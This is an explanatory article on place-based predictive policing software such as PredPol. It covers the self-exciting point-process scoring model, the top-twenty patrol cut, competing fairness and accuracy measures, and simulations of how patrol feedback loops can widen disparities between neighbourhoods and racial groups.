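# Predictive policing with point-process models: how patrol allocation can harm some groups more than others

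## Forecasting where crime will be recorded, and what counts as unequal harm

Place-based predictive policing uses a statistical model to forecast where crimes will enter police records, so that a force can send patrols there in advance. The forecast covers small squares of a map for a single day or shift. Place-based systems rank only locations, unlike systems that score people by their estimated risk of committing or suffering violence. Police forces in the United States and Britain began testing the approach in the early 2010s, mostly against burglary and car crime. The best-known product was PredPol, software from a California company of the same name.

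Critics feared that the software would send officers back to the neighbourhoods of colour that they had always patrolled most. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol replied that its algorithm protected civil rights because it used no data on race. That does not rule out the problem, because crime records can reflect past policing even without data on race. How much they do so depends on how crimes come to be recorded and on what officers do with the forecast.

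### The working day

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) ran their model in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) between November 2011 and January 2013. Once an hour, a program on the department's records server sent out the date, time, address and type of each new burglary, car theft or theft from a vehicle. At four each morning, the model recalculated its settings from the previous 365 days of records. It then scored every cell, a 150-metre square roughly the size of a city block. Each score was the cell's long-run rate of recorded crime plus a temporary increase after each recent crime.

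The twenty cells with the highest scores became the boxes for the shift. Commanders printed a map of them, with the nearest cross streets, and handed it out at roll call. Officers were to "get in the box" whenever they had time between calls. Their superiors prescribed no tactics, so one team might chat with residents while another enforced laws against minor offences. Officers logged each entry and exit on the car's computer terminal, and visits averaged about 20 minutes.

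The boxes covered between 0.4 and 1.3 percent of a division's land, and they often stayed in the same place even though they were recalculated daily. In the Southwest Division, 97 percent of the model's boxes reappeared the next day and 62 percent were still on the map thirty days later. People who live on a high-scoring block can therefore expect extra patrols for weeks.

Some officers doubted that the forecasts were useful. Santa Clara Magazine's *To catch a thief* describes an LAPD sergeant, Frank Albarran, visiting two of the boxes marked on his map. The first was on an empty residential street in North Hollywood, where he could find no reason for the visit. The second was on a busy boulevard where he already knew thieves were breaking into parked cars. He complained that the map did not show what crime to expect or whom to watch. George Mohler, the mathematician behind the model, answered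 that the aim was to deter crime by being present, not to make arrests. But an officer given only a location has a good deal of discretion, and much of the possible harm depends on how the officer uses it.

### From hot spots to PredPol

Predictive policing grew out of hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols on small places with much recorded crime. In the earlier trials that Mohler and colleagues summarise, random patrol had a negligible effect, because most places have little crime to prevent, but concentrated patrol did better. In a Philadelphia experiment, recruits walked 60 hot spots for sixteen hours a day, five days a week, and those places had 23 percent fewer crimes than the comparison areas. The organisers had ranked places by three years of crime counts, weighting recent years more heavily, and kept the same list throughout. By then police departments were used to working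 from maps. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a 1998 survey in which 36 percent of American agencies with more than 100 officers could produce digital crime maps. A few years later, over 70 percent used such maps to find hot spots.

Research on burglary suggested that a fixed list misses short-term rises in risk. After a break-in, the risk to the same house and its neighbours goes up for a while, a pattern criminologists call near-repeat victimisation. Mohler told the magazine that this happens because burglars work close to home, know which houses are easy and go back to where they succeeded. Johnson, McKenzie and Wong, in *Predictive Policing*, trace PredPol's mathematics to a model of this behaviour, in which burglars wander over a grid of houses and each burglary makes the house and those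 around it more attractive for a time. For practical forecasting, Mohler borrowed the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model from seismology, which describes how one earthquake raises the short-term rate of others.

Mohler had joined the project at the University of California, Los Angeles, where the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and the mathematician Andrea Bertozzi were already working with the LAPD. A crime analyst in Santa Cruz read about the work in 2010 and offered his department as a test site. Officers there received a map of ten boxes at the start of each shift. The LAPD followed late in 2011, at the urging of Captain Sean Malinowski, who had helped coin the term "predictive policing" in a 2008 article with the department's chief, William Bratton. The federal National Institute of Justice had also funded seven agencies to develop predictive models in 2009, according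 to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank.

Mohler and Brantingham founded PredPol in January 2012, about two months after the Los Angeles trial began. *PredPol celebrates seventh anniversary* (Santa Cruz Tech Beat, 2019), which gives the company's own history, places it in environmental criminology, which studies the circumstances of crimes rather than the character of offenders. By 2019 PredPol was the most widely used product of its kind in the United States. The company later renamed itself Geolitica, and SoundThinking, another police technology company, absorbed it in 2023.

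PredPol's two founders also co-wrote much of the evidence on their product. They co-wrote the Los Angeles trial, the study that used the trial's data to look for racial bias in arrests, and a proposed correction for unequal patrols. Mohler was the company's chief scientist while he held a university post, according to his interview in Data Science Weekly's *Predictive Policing*. The papers disclose the connection. The 2015 trial paper had seven authors. Two had founded PredPol, three sat on its board of advisors, and two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police, the forces that took part.

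This does not make the results wrong, and choosing the map at random each day limited how far the researchers could favour their own model. But they chose the outcomes and the statistical tests, and there are still few independent trials of commercial products. Some critics have commitments too. The mathematical survey by Johnson and colleagues has three authors, two of whom had signed an open letter calling on mathematicians to boycott work with the police.

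### Reported and discovered incidents

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents, which residents tell the police about, from discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol. Burglaries mostly enter police records as reported incidents, because a householder finds the broken window and calls. Drug possession is mostly discovered, because nobody involved has a reason to complain. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that, across all crime, about 80 percent of reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6 percent from police on the scene.

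Patrols affect records of discovered and reported incidents differently. Officers can discover incidents only where they go, so if a model learns from discovered incidents, past patrols partly determine its data. This can start a feedback loop in which patrols produce records that lead to more patrolling in the same places. A victim can call the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby, so Ensign and colleagues treat reported incidents as outside the loop.

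Reported incidents have a different weakness, because many victims never call the police. According to American survey figures quoted by Akpinar and colleagues, the police hear of 63 percent of robberies and 61 percent of aggravated assaults, but only 38 percent of simple assaults and 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults. Some victims fear reprisals or know the offender, and others expect the police to think the matter trivial. An officer may also record a complaint as a lesser crime, or not at all. If two areas have different reporting rates, the one that reports less will look safer than it is. Policing can also influence reporting rates over time. Mohler, Raje and colleagues note in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* that residents who wait too long for a response grow cynical about the police, and that areas which depend on residents'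 calls may then under-report.

Ensign and colleagues conclude that PredPol predicts where incidents will be reported or discovered, not where crime will happen. Any model of police data may likewise learn patterns of reporting and police attention along with patterns of crime, and *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) makes the same point about newer methods.

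Much of the dispute about bias is over which incidents a system used. The best-known simulation of PredPol's algorithm, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac in 2016, used police records of drug crime in Oakland. PredPol has said that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests, and the Los Angeles trial covered only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. In the Pittsburgh trial described in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), the researchers left out arrests and drug offences because such data could bias the forecast. The Oakland result is therefore a reason for caution about using police drug records, but it is weak evidence about a system that uses burglary reports, where unequal reporting can bias the forecasts instead.

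### Too much patrol and too little

Both heavy patrols and a lack of patrols can harm residents. Where patrols are heavy, residents face more stops, searches and arrests, some of which serve no purpose. The software's map may also change how officers interpret what they see. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson gives the example of a person standing with a bag and looking at a building, whom an officer may be quicker to stop and frisk if the software has marked the street for burglary. Lum and Isaac, whose conclusions appear in The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020), add that heavy police scrutiny is associated with worse mental and physical health, and that each additional contact is another occasion for police violence.

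Thin patrols harm the victims of crimes that an officer's presence might have prevented. The same neighbourhood can be harmed both by policing and by a lack of it. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) trace the 2015 Baltimore protests, which followed Freddie Gray's death from injuries sustained in police custody, to surveillance and wrongful arrests in Black neighbourhoods and to slow responses when residents there called for help. Drawing on the legal scholar Michelle Alexander, they add that a police presence that reassures people in a White neighbourhood may cause fear in a Black one. Neighbourhoods with equal patrol hours can therefore differ in how much the patrols harm or benefit them.

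### Measuring disparity

Researchers have nonetheless had to choose something to count.

In their paper on fairness, Mohler and colleagues measure patrol per resident for each racial group. They count how many of the group's members live inside the day's patrol boxes, average this count over all days, and divide by the group's total population in the city. If the results are equal across groups, each group receives the same amount of patrol per person.

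**Patrols per crime.** Ensign and colleagues argue that an area's share of the police should equal its share of the crime. They reason that if a city had exactly enough officers to stop all crime, this division would stop it everywhere. Semsar and colleagues express this idea as a police-to-crime ratio, which is an area's share of patrols divided by its share of crime. A ratio above 1 indicates over-policing, and a ratio below 1 indicates under-policing.

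*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, compares arrests per reported crime inside the boxes marked for patrol on days with the model's map and days with a human analyst's map. This measure comes closer to what officers do, but it omits most of their contacts with the public. By the paper's figures, the LAPD has about 1.5 million such contacts a year, of which 1.6 percent are arrests. The arrests can be for any offence, so a drug arrest counts in a box that the model chose because of burglaries.

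These measures conflict even in a simple case. Suppose areas A and B each have 10,000 residents, and the police recorded 100 crimes in A last month and 300 in B. The department has twenty boxes to place.

| Boxes in A and B | Boxes per 1,000 residents | Boxes per 100 crimes | Police-to-crime ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 10.0 and 3.3 | 2.0 and 0.67 |
| 5 and 15 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 5.0 and 5.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
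| 0 and 20 | 0 and 2.0 | 0 and 6.7 | 0 and 1.33 |

Equality by residents requires the same number of boxes in each area, while equality by crime requires three times as many in B. The twenty boxes can be divided to satisfy both only if the two areas have the same crime rate per resident. Comparing arrests per crime can hide differences per resident. If every box leads to two arrests, placing 5 boxes in A and 15 in B gives ten arrests per 100 crimes in both areas, but a resident of B is three times as likely to live near an arrest.

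The last row of the table is included because the Los Angeles system chose the twenty highest-scoring cells instead of dividing boxes in proportion to any quantity. If B's crime is concentrated on a few blocks and A's is spread thinly, all twenty boxes can fall in B, which is unequal by either standard.

Segregation turns differences between areas into differences between racial groups. If 8,000 of B's residents and 2,000 of A's are Black, then with 5 boxes in A and 15 in B, Black residents live with an average of 1.3 boxes per 1,000 people and everyone else with 0.7. Equalising these figures means that patrols cover less crime. In a hypothetical example from the criminologist Andrew Wheeler (*New preprint*, 2018), the patrolled places account for 30 crimes before the adjustment and 17 after.

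Whether that trade-off is justified depends on how the 300 crimes in B came to be recorded, which can't be determined from the monthly totals of 100 in A and 300 in B. If victims reported all of them, and people in A and B report at the same rate, then B has three times as many victims and an equal split withholds protection from them. If officers discovered 200 of them because they were already patrolling B more heavily, then residents reported 100 crimes in each area, and fifteen boxes in B would be too many. If victims report one crime in four in A and three in four in B, then each area had 400 crimes, and a split proportional to recorded crime leaves A with half the patrols it should have.

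## How the model scores a map cell

The model in the Los Angeles trial had no information about how a crime had entered the records. A burglary that a householder phoned in and a car break-in that a patrol happened to see would go into the same formula with the same weight. In that formula, which according to Johnson and colleagues is also the basis of PredPol's patent, the score of cell n at time t is

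λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − t_i))

The score λ_n(t) is the expected rate of recorded crime in the cell at time t, in crimes per day. Its constant part, μ_n, is the background rate. The sum adds one term for each earlier crime in the cell, where t_i is the time of that crime. Each term depends on θ, the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers, and on ω, which sets how fast the effect fades. The average wait between a crime and one that it triggers is 1/ω days. A new crime immediately raises the score by θω, and the increase then shrinks by the same fraction every day.

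If θ is below 1, each chain of crimes dies out, like an epidemic in which each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If θ is 0.3, a background crime directly triggers 0.3 further crimes on average, or about 0.43 in total when we include the crimes that those trigger in turn.

Each cell has its own background rate, but Mohler and colleagues estimated θ and ω for all cells together, so a new burglary raises the score by the same amount in every cell. The sum includes only crimes inside the cell. If a street forms the edge of a cell, a burglary on one side adds nothing to the score for the houses opposite, even though the risk to neighbours was one reason for using such a model.

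Some descriptions of PredPol's algorithm, such as the one in Chiodo's *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), also include equations for how burglars wander over a grid of houses. The trial's formula has no term for this movement, and the program could calculate a cell's score without those equations.

### A worked example

Suppose θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. Cell A has a background rate of 0.02 crimes per day, or about seven a year, and cell B has 0.04, or about fifteen a year. Neither has had a crime recently, so B ranks higher. Then someone breaks into a house in A, which adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to A's score.

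| Days since the crime in A | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 7 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| 14 | 0.027 | 0.040 |

A outranks B until 0.03 × exp(−0.1t) falls to 0.02, which takes 4.05 days. If only one of the two cells can have a box, it goes to A for about four days and then back to B. Under the model, the expected number of triggered crimes in A is 0.1 during those four days and another 0.2 after the box has gone.

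A second crime in A on the fourth day would raise the score to 0.07 and keep A ahead for nine more days. A late report has less effect. If the residents of A were on holiday and reported the burglary a week after it happened, most of the period of raised risk would have passed before the program received the report. A's score would then be 0.035, and A would never get the box.

### Fitting the model to a year of records

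Police records don't show which crimes earlier crimes triggered. The program therefore has to work out the probable origin of each crime and the values of μ, θ and ω at the same time, although each depends on the other. It uses a standard method called expectation-maximisation, which alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess for μ, θ and ω.
2. For each crime, calculate the cell's score at the moment it happened and see how much each part contributed. The probability that crime j was a background crime is μ_n / λ_n(t_j). The probability that an earlier crime i triggered it is θω exp(−ω(t_j − t_i)) / λ_n(t_j). For each crime, these probabilities add up to 1.
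3. Re-estimate the parameters from these probabilities. The new θ is the sum of all the triggering probabilities divided by the number of crimes. The new 1/ω is the average gap between crimes, with each pair weighted by its triggering probability. The new μ_n is the sum of the background probabilities in the cell divided by the number of days.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

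In cell A, the probability that one burglary triggered another four days later is 50 percent, because background and triggering each contribute about 0.02 to the score. If the second burglary comes thirty days after the first, the probability is 7 percent. In cell B, where the background rate is higher, the probability after four days is 33 percent. The final θ is the share of all recorded crimes that the model attributes to earlier ones.

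The method searches for the parameter values that make the recorded pattern of crimes most probable, but past patrols helped form that pattern. In *A Self-limiting Hawkes Process*, Martin Short, who had helped run the Los Angeles trial, and Jack Olinde point out that if patrols prevented some crimes after earlier ones, the fitted values already include that effect in some unknown way. To test this, they simulated crimes from known parameters and then removed some, so that each recent crime lowered the chance of another, as a police response might. The standard fit to the remaining crimes gave wrong values for the background rate and the amount of triggering, and the errors grew with the strength of the police response. The estimated speed of decay was much less sensitive. A fit that allowed for the response recovered the parameters about as well as the standard method did on undisturbed data,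 but in this test the researchers gave it the true strength and duration of the response, which no police department knows.

The Los Angeles model used no census data and no map of bars, car parks or other places that attract crime, so a cell's long-run risk comes entirely from its own record of past crime. The length of the model's time window determines how long a past crime counts. Mohler and colleagues call their 365-day window subjective, though in line with other hot spots research, and Chiodo gives 180 days for PredPol.

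A crime raises the score in two ways. In the example, it adds 0.03 through triggering, most of which disappears within a few weeks. It also raises the background rate at the next fit. If the model treats it as a background crime, it adds 1/365, or about 0.003, for every day of the following year. (The table above leaves this out, and including it would keep A ahead of B for about a day and a half longer.) Over the year, this second effect adds up to one expected crime, compared with 0.3 from triggering. With a 180-day window, the daily addition would be twice as large and last half as long.

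### The top-twenty cut

The Southwest Division had about 1,500 cells and the Foothill Division about 5,300. In each division, only twenty cells became boxes per twelve-hour shift in Southwest and North Hollywood, or per day in Foothill. The other cells got no box, even if their scores were almost as high.

Suppose the twentieth cell has a score of 0.0401 and the twenty-first has 0.0399. In the trial, a box received an average of 31 minutes of patrol a day, so the twentieth cell gets 31 minutes and the twenty-first gets none. If the department divided those 31 minutes between the two cells in proportion to their scores, each would get about 15.5 minutes.

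Chance can easily produce differences this small between scores. A cell with a true rate of 0.04 has about fifteen crimes in an average year, but random variation alone will often produce eleven or eighteen, which gives an estimated background rate of 0.03 or 0.05. Two blocks with the same underlying risk can therefore easily fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. Each crime stays in the data for a year, so a block with a high count due to chance can keep its box for months.

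Even the cells the model picked had few crimes. Over 117 days when officers in Southwest used the analyst's map, 46 crimes fell inside the model's cells, or roughly one for every hundred cells per shift. An officer who visits one of these cells will almost never find a crime on the model's list happening there.

The cut also magnifies systematic differences in the records. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have twenty blocks, all with the same amount of crime, but the records for the first run 10 percent higher. If the scores had no random variation, all twenty boxes would go to the first neighbourhood. In practice some would go to the second by chance, but the difference in patrols could still be far larger than the difference in records.

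White and Hunt (2022), in *Measuring How Relatively “Good” a Hot-spot Map Is*, treat choosing the best hot spots as a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to fit as much crime as possible into a fixed area. Each cell is normally either in or out. If all cells are the same size, the best choice is the cells with the most crime, up to the area limit, because swapping one of them for a lower-ranked cell can only reduce the total. The top-twenty rule is therefore correct if the only goal is to capture the most predicted crime in twenty cells. A department that also cares about how patrols are spread has other options. White and Hunt note, for example, that officers could give an area a fraction of the usual hours.

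### How often the boxes moved

In the example, a single burglary is enough to move a box, but this was uncommon in Southwest, where Mohler and colleagues compared the maps over time.

| Share of boxes in the same place | Next day | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 97% | 62% |
| Analyst | 27% | 3% |

The model changed fewer than one of its twenty boxes a day on average, and had replaced only five after fifteen days. The analyst changed about fifteen a day, because the LAPD's analysts worked from maps of the past week and placed boxes near small clusters of recent crimes. The analyst's boxes were more likely to be in the same places again after about seven days, which suggests that the analyst also considered the day of the week.

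A fixed list of hot spots would score 100 percent in both columns, so over short periods the model was closer to such a list than to the analyst's map. The model evidently chose boxes mainly by their background rates. The analyst's method spread the burden of patrols over many blocks for a day or so each, while the model concentrated it on a few blocks for weeks. If those blocks were on the map because of an error in the records, their residents would have felt the consequences for weeks.

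### Triggering or a lasting difference between places

The Los Angeles formula assumes an exponential curve, but an earlier version did not. *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), by Mohler, Short and colleagues, used records of 5,376 burglaries from 2004 and 2005 in an 18-kilometre square of the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles. Its model combined a background rate that varied over the map and over time with a triggering effect that could take any shape in time and space. Unlike the trial's formula, this model let a burglary raise the risk at neighbouring addresses.

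The researchers fitted this model with stochastic declustering, a method from seismology. They began with a guess at the probability that each burglary was a background event or the result of a particular earlier one. The program then used these probabilities to randomly label each burglary as either a background event or the "offspring" of an earlier burglary. It smoothed the background events into a map of long-run risk, and the distances and delays between parents and offspring into a triggering curve. It used the map and curve to calculate new probabilities, labeled the burglaries again, and repeated the process 75 times.

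In the last round, the model classified 706 burglaries, or 13.1 percent, as offspring, and about 63 percent of those were at the same house as the parent. The added risk reached 50 to 100 metres from the first house, more along streets than in other directions. It was highest after one or two days, probably because some burglars hit several houses in one spree, and rose again slightly after about a week. After seven to ten days it fell to an intermediate level and stayed there for several hundred days.

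Criminologists have two explanations for repeated burglaries at the same address, called "boost" and "flag". In the first, a burglary makes another more likely, for instance because the burglar now knows the house. In the second, the house has a lasting weakness, such as a hidden back door, that attracts burglars whether or not one has been there before. A triggering effect that lasts for most of a year is hard to tell from a house that is simply easy to burgle. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two is difficult in general, but they say their method has the benefit of doing so automatically.

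Reinhart and Greenhouse (2018), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, show how a model can mistake a difference in background rates for triggering. Suppose no crime ever triggers another, but one block has twenty crimes a year and a second block has two. A model that gives both the same background rate, eleven a year, predicts a crime every 33 days on each, on average. Crimes on the first block occur every 18 days on average, and the model can account for the extra crimes only by attributing them to earlier ones.

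The two statisticians tested this with 100 simulations in which two features of places affected crime. When they left one feature out of the model, the estimate of θ was too high by 0.18 on average, and the estimated time for the effect to fade was 70 percent too long. They then fitted their model to 2,892 burglaries that the Pittsburgh police recorded in one year. When population density was the model's only information about places, θ was 0.76. When they added home ownership, the share of young men, the share of Black residents and whether anyone lived on the block, θ fell to 0.59. The pattern of errors suggested that important differences between places were still missing from the model and that the true θ was lower.

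Missing records can have the opposite effect. In another of their simulations, the true θ was 0.5, but the data excluded crimes triggered beyond the edge of the map, and the model estimated it at 0.34. Pittsburgh's universities have their own police forces, whose records were not in the data, and the model predicted more burglaries around the campuses than the city police recorded.

The estimates of triggering, 13 percent in Los Angeles and 59 to 76 percent in Pittsburgh, are not directly comparable because they come from different cities and cover different distances. But the Pittsburgh estimate changed by 17 points on the same burglaries only because the researchers described the places better, so a high θ is weak evidence that one crime causes another. *Flexible and Scalable Bayesian Modelling of Spatio-Temporal Hawkes Processes* (2026), which fits a more flexible model to shootings in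 Chicago and break-ins in Vancouver, concludes that "crime triggers more crime" in these data. Its triggering effects are concentrated in short distances and times, which is consistent with that conclusion, but any local difference that its background rate failed to capture would also show up in those effects.

The Los Angeles trial's formula is less prone to this error than a model that describes places by only a few features, because each cell has its own background rate. But that rate is constant over time. If a building site attracts thieves for two months, or a two-month campaign leads officers to record more offences on a block, the model can only attribute the cluster partly to triggering and partly to a permanent feature of the block.

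The confusion may do little damage to the forecast, since a risky block gets a high score under either explanation. It matters more when deciding whether to send a patrol. A temporary increase in risk is a good reason for a few days of extra visits, but a lasting risk may call for better locks or lighting instead. Repeated patrols would leave its cause in place and expose residents to more stops.

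Correcting the error can also bring back information that PredPol deliberately left out. In the Pittsburgh model, a block where all residents were Black had about twice the background burglary rate of an otherwise similar block with no Black residents. Reinhart and Greenhouse think this probably reflects poverty, which their data did not include. They wanted to understand burglary, and they don't propose using racial composition to direct patrols. But a department that adopted such a model unchanged would rank blocks partly by their residents' race.

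### The predictive accuracy index

Researchers usually compare forecasts by counting how many later crimes fall inside the chosen areas. The share of crimes captured, or hit rate, is easy to raise by choosing a larger area, and a map that marks the whole city captures everything. Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, therefore divided the hit rate by the share of the area marked:

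PAI = (n/N) / (a/A)

The predictive accuracy index (PAI) is (n/N)/(a/A), where n is the number of crimes in the marked areas, N is the number in the whole study area, a is the size of the marked areas and A is the size of the whole study area. A map that captures 80 percent of crimes in 40 percent of the area scores 2, and a map that does no better than chance scores 1.

The predictive accuracy index (PAI) depends heavily on the size of the study area. In the trial by Mohler and colleagues, the model scored 85.2 in Maidstone, a division of the Kent police, and 3.5 in Southwest Los Angeles. It captured 9.8 percent of crimes in Maidstone and 4.7 percent in Southwest, so its hit rate was about twice as high in Maidstone, while its PAI was about 24 times as high. Most of the gap comes from the size of the divisions. Twenty boxes cover 0.45 square kilometres, which is 0.11 percent of Maidstone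 but 1.3 percent of Southwest. Doubling the area of Southwest by adding land with no crime would double the model's PAI to 7, even though the boxes would capture no more crimes. The mix of crimes and the length of the forecast also affect the PAI. It is a fair way to compare two methods in the same division with the same number of boxes, but on its own it is almost useless for judging how good a product is.

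The PAI also depends on how much of the map a method marks. Since crime is densest in a few spots, the PAI tends to be highest for a map that marks only those. In some of Reinhart and Greenhouse's simulations, the best score went to a map with a single 100-metre cell, which would be useless to a police force. In an example from *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* (2020), a model that found only the largest of fifteen hot spots outscored another model for the same reason. *A note on averaging prediction accuracy, Green's functions and other kernels* (2021) shows mathematically that finding the area with the highest possible PAI is not a well-posed problem.

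The 2020 paper proposes penalizing the marking of too little area by raising the area share a/A to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives the ordinary PAI and a power of 0 gives the hit rate, but someone still has to choose the power. *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* (2020) instead plots the PAI for a range of area sizes, which at least shows whether one method is better across the range or only at a convenient size. According to White and Hunt, the ordinary PAI was still the dominant measure in practice in 2022.

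A model that scores well on any of these measures may still lead to poor patrol choices. The Los Angeles model is fitted to the records of every cell, but only the order of the cells near the top affects the map. Mohler and colleagues warn that the many low- and medium-risk cells can distort the estimates for the riskiest ones, and they suggest using methods from search engines that directly optimise the top of a ranking. The same problem had already appeared in the 2011 study, where a standard statistical test favoured smoothing the background map over about 300 metres, but smoothing over 130 metres captured more burglaries.

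Patrols that follow a map can also change how accurate it appears. If a patrol deters a burglary, the prediction counts as a failure, while an offence that officers discover in a box can count as a success if the forecast covers that type of offence. In the trial, the researchers avoided this by measuring the model's accuracy on days when officers did not have its map.

That precaution does not remove bias from the records, because the crimes used to test a forecast come from the same source as the crimes used to make it. In the earlier example, areas A and B each have 400 crimes, but victims report one in four in A and three in four in B. If the areas are the same size and crime is spread evenly within each, a map with all twenty boxes in B will capture three times as many recorded crimes as a map with all twenty in A. Its PAI will therefore be three times as high, although both maps cover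 the same amount of actual crime.

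## Feedback when the police's own discoveries train the model

Patrols can also change the records that the next forecast depends on. Take the two cells on either side of the top-twenty cut, with scores of 0.0401 and 0.0399. Suppose that equally many people carry drugs in both, and that the force includes drug possession among the crimes it forecasts. The feedback loop then runs like this:

1. The first cell gets a box and the second does not.
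2. On one visit, an officer searches someone, finds drugs and files a record. People carry drugs in the second cell too, but no officer is there to find them.
3. The program adds the new record to its data. With the settings from the earlier example, the first cell's score jumps to about 0.07, and the lasting part of the increase alone is more than ten times the original gap between the cells.
4. The first cell keeps its box, and every further visit is another chance to discover something.

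Arrest figures from New York illustrate how strongly discoveries can depend on police strategy. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites a study in which arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police department began to focus on minor offences. The department also moved its enforcement from transit and tourist areas to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003, while arrests by the housing police rose from none in 1994 to 3,769. A model trained on these records would have forecast a sharp rise in marijuana crime in public housing.

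There is good evidence that patrols affect crime records, at least for drug offences. Whether the full feedback loop matters depends on how many of the model's records come from police discoveries and on how the force turns the model's scores into patrols. Almost all the evidence on this question comes from simulations.

### The Oakland study

To measure bias in police records, researchers need something to compare them with, but no city has a complete list of its crimes. In *To predict and serve* (2016), Kristian Lum of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) and William Isaac therefore studied drug crime, because health surveys collect data on drug use without involving the police.

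They started with the Oakland police department's records of drug crime in 2010 and 2011. For comparison, they estimated how many drug users lived in each 150-metre square by combining answers to the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's real demographics.

The two maps looked very different. Police had made most of their drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The estimated drug users were spread much more evenly, and their number in each area depended mainly on how many people lived there.

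Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have marked each square for patrol. Black residents would have been subject to targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly the same in all three groups. Low-income households would also have been targeted at disproportionately high rates.

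Up to this point, the study contained no feedback, because the simulated patrols did not affect the data. The algorithm reproduced the twofold disparity already in the records. A human analyst with the same records might have drawn much the same map. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum and Isaac say that any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from this data.

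Lum and Isaac added feedback in a second simulation. Whenever the algorithm marked a square, they increased the number of crimes recorded there that day by 20 percent and fed the extra crimes into the next forecasts. Compared with the first run, the gap between the predicted crime rate in marked squares and the rate elsewhere kept growing, a result they describe as "selection bias meets confirmation bias".

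The second simulation supports a more limited conclusion than the study's reputation suggests. The 20 percent is added to each day's real records, not to earlier additions, so a square that the algorithm marked every day would end the year with 20 percent more records. That is enough to keep the square marked, but it is small next to the two-hundredfold gap already in the police records at the start. Lum and Isaac measured the growing gap between squares, but they did not measure whether the disparity between racial groups grew with it.

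Critics have questioned comparing police records with where drug users live, since people also use and sell drugs elsewhere. HRDAG replies that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs, and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than dealing. But police can arrest someone for possession far from home, and some of the concentration in the records may reflect real street dealing. The survey estimates are also valid only if national patterns of drug use hold in Oakland. These weaknesses make the size of the bias uncertain, though it's hard to see how they could explain most of a two-hundredfold difference. They do not affect the feedback simulation, which did not use the survey.

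### One officer and two areas

Ensign and colleagues, who worked with Lum and Isaac's code and data, studied where such a loop leads in the long run. They reduced the problem to one officer who visits one of two areas each day. Their model is an urn with red balls for crimes recorded in the first area and black balls for crimes recorded in the second. Each morning, someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the area that matches its colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The officer's chance of visiting an area is therefore proportional to the number of crimes already recorded there.

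The assumptions are generous to the police, because officers discover crime at its true rate in any area they visit and have no prejudice about whom to search. The system also has a modest goal, which is only to divide visits in proportion to crime.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. The first area's share of visits eventually settles, but it can settle at any value. That value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. With 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents in Oakland's two busiest areas, the first area's share would very probably settle within three points of 62 percent. The officer never finds out that the areas are equal, because the area with more records gets more visits and therefore produces more discoveries. If the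 officer chose where to go by tossing a fair coin, the discoveries would soon show equal rates.

If the crime rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. Suppose a visit has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime in the first area and an 11 percent chance in the second. The correct division of visits is 48 to 52, but in the urn model all visits eventually go to the second area. This happens because an area's records grow in proportion to the records it already has, multiplied by its crime rate. The difference compounds, as it does between two savings accounts with different interest rates, until the second area has practically all the records.

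However, the runaway can take a very long time. In this model, the second area's records grow by about 1.1 percent whenever the first area's grow by 1 percent. If both start with 100 records, the second area will have twice as many as the first only when the first has about 100,000. At roughly one discovery every ten days, that takes about 8,000 years. The process is faster if old records expire. If records last a year on average, the ratio between the areas grows by about 10 percent a year, ignoring chance, and reaches two to one after a little over seven years. For areas with similar crime rates, the uneven records that a police force starts with are likely to matter more in practice than the final runaway.

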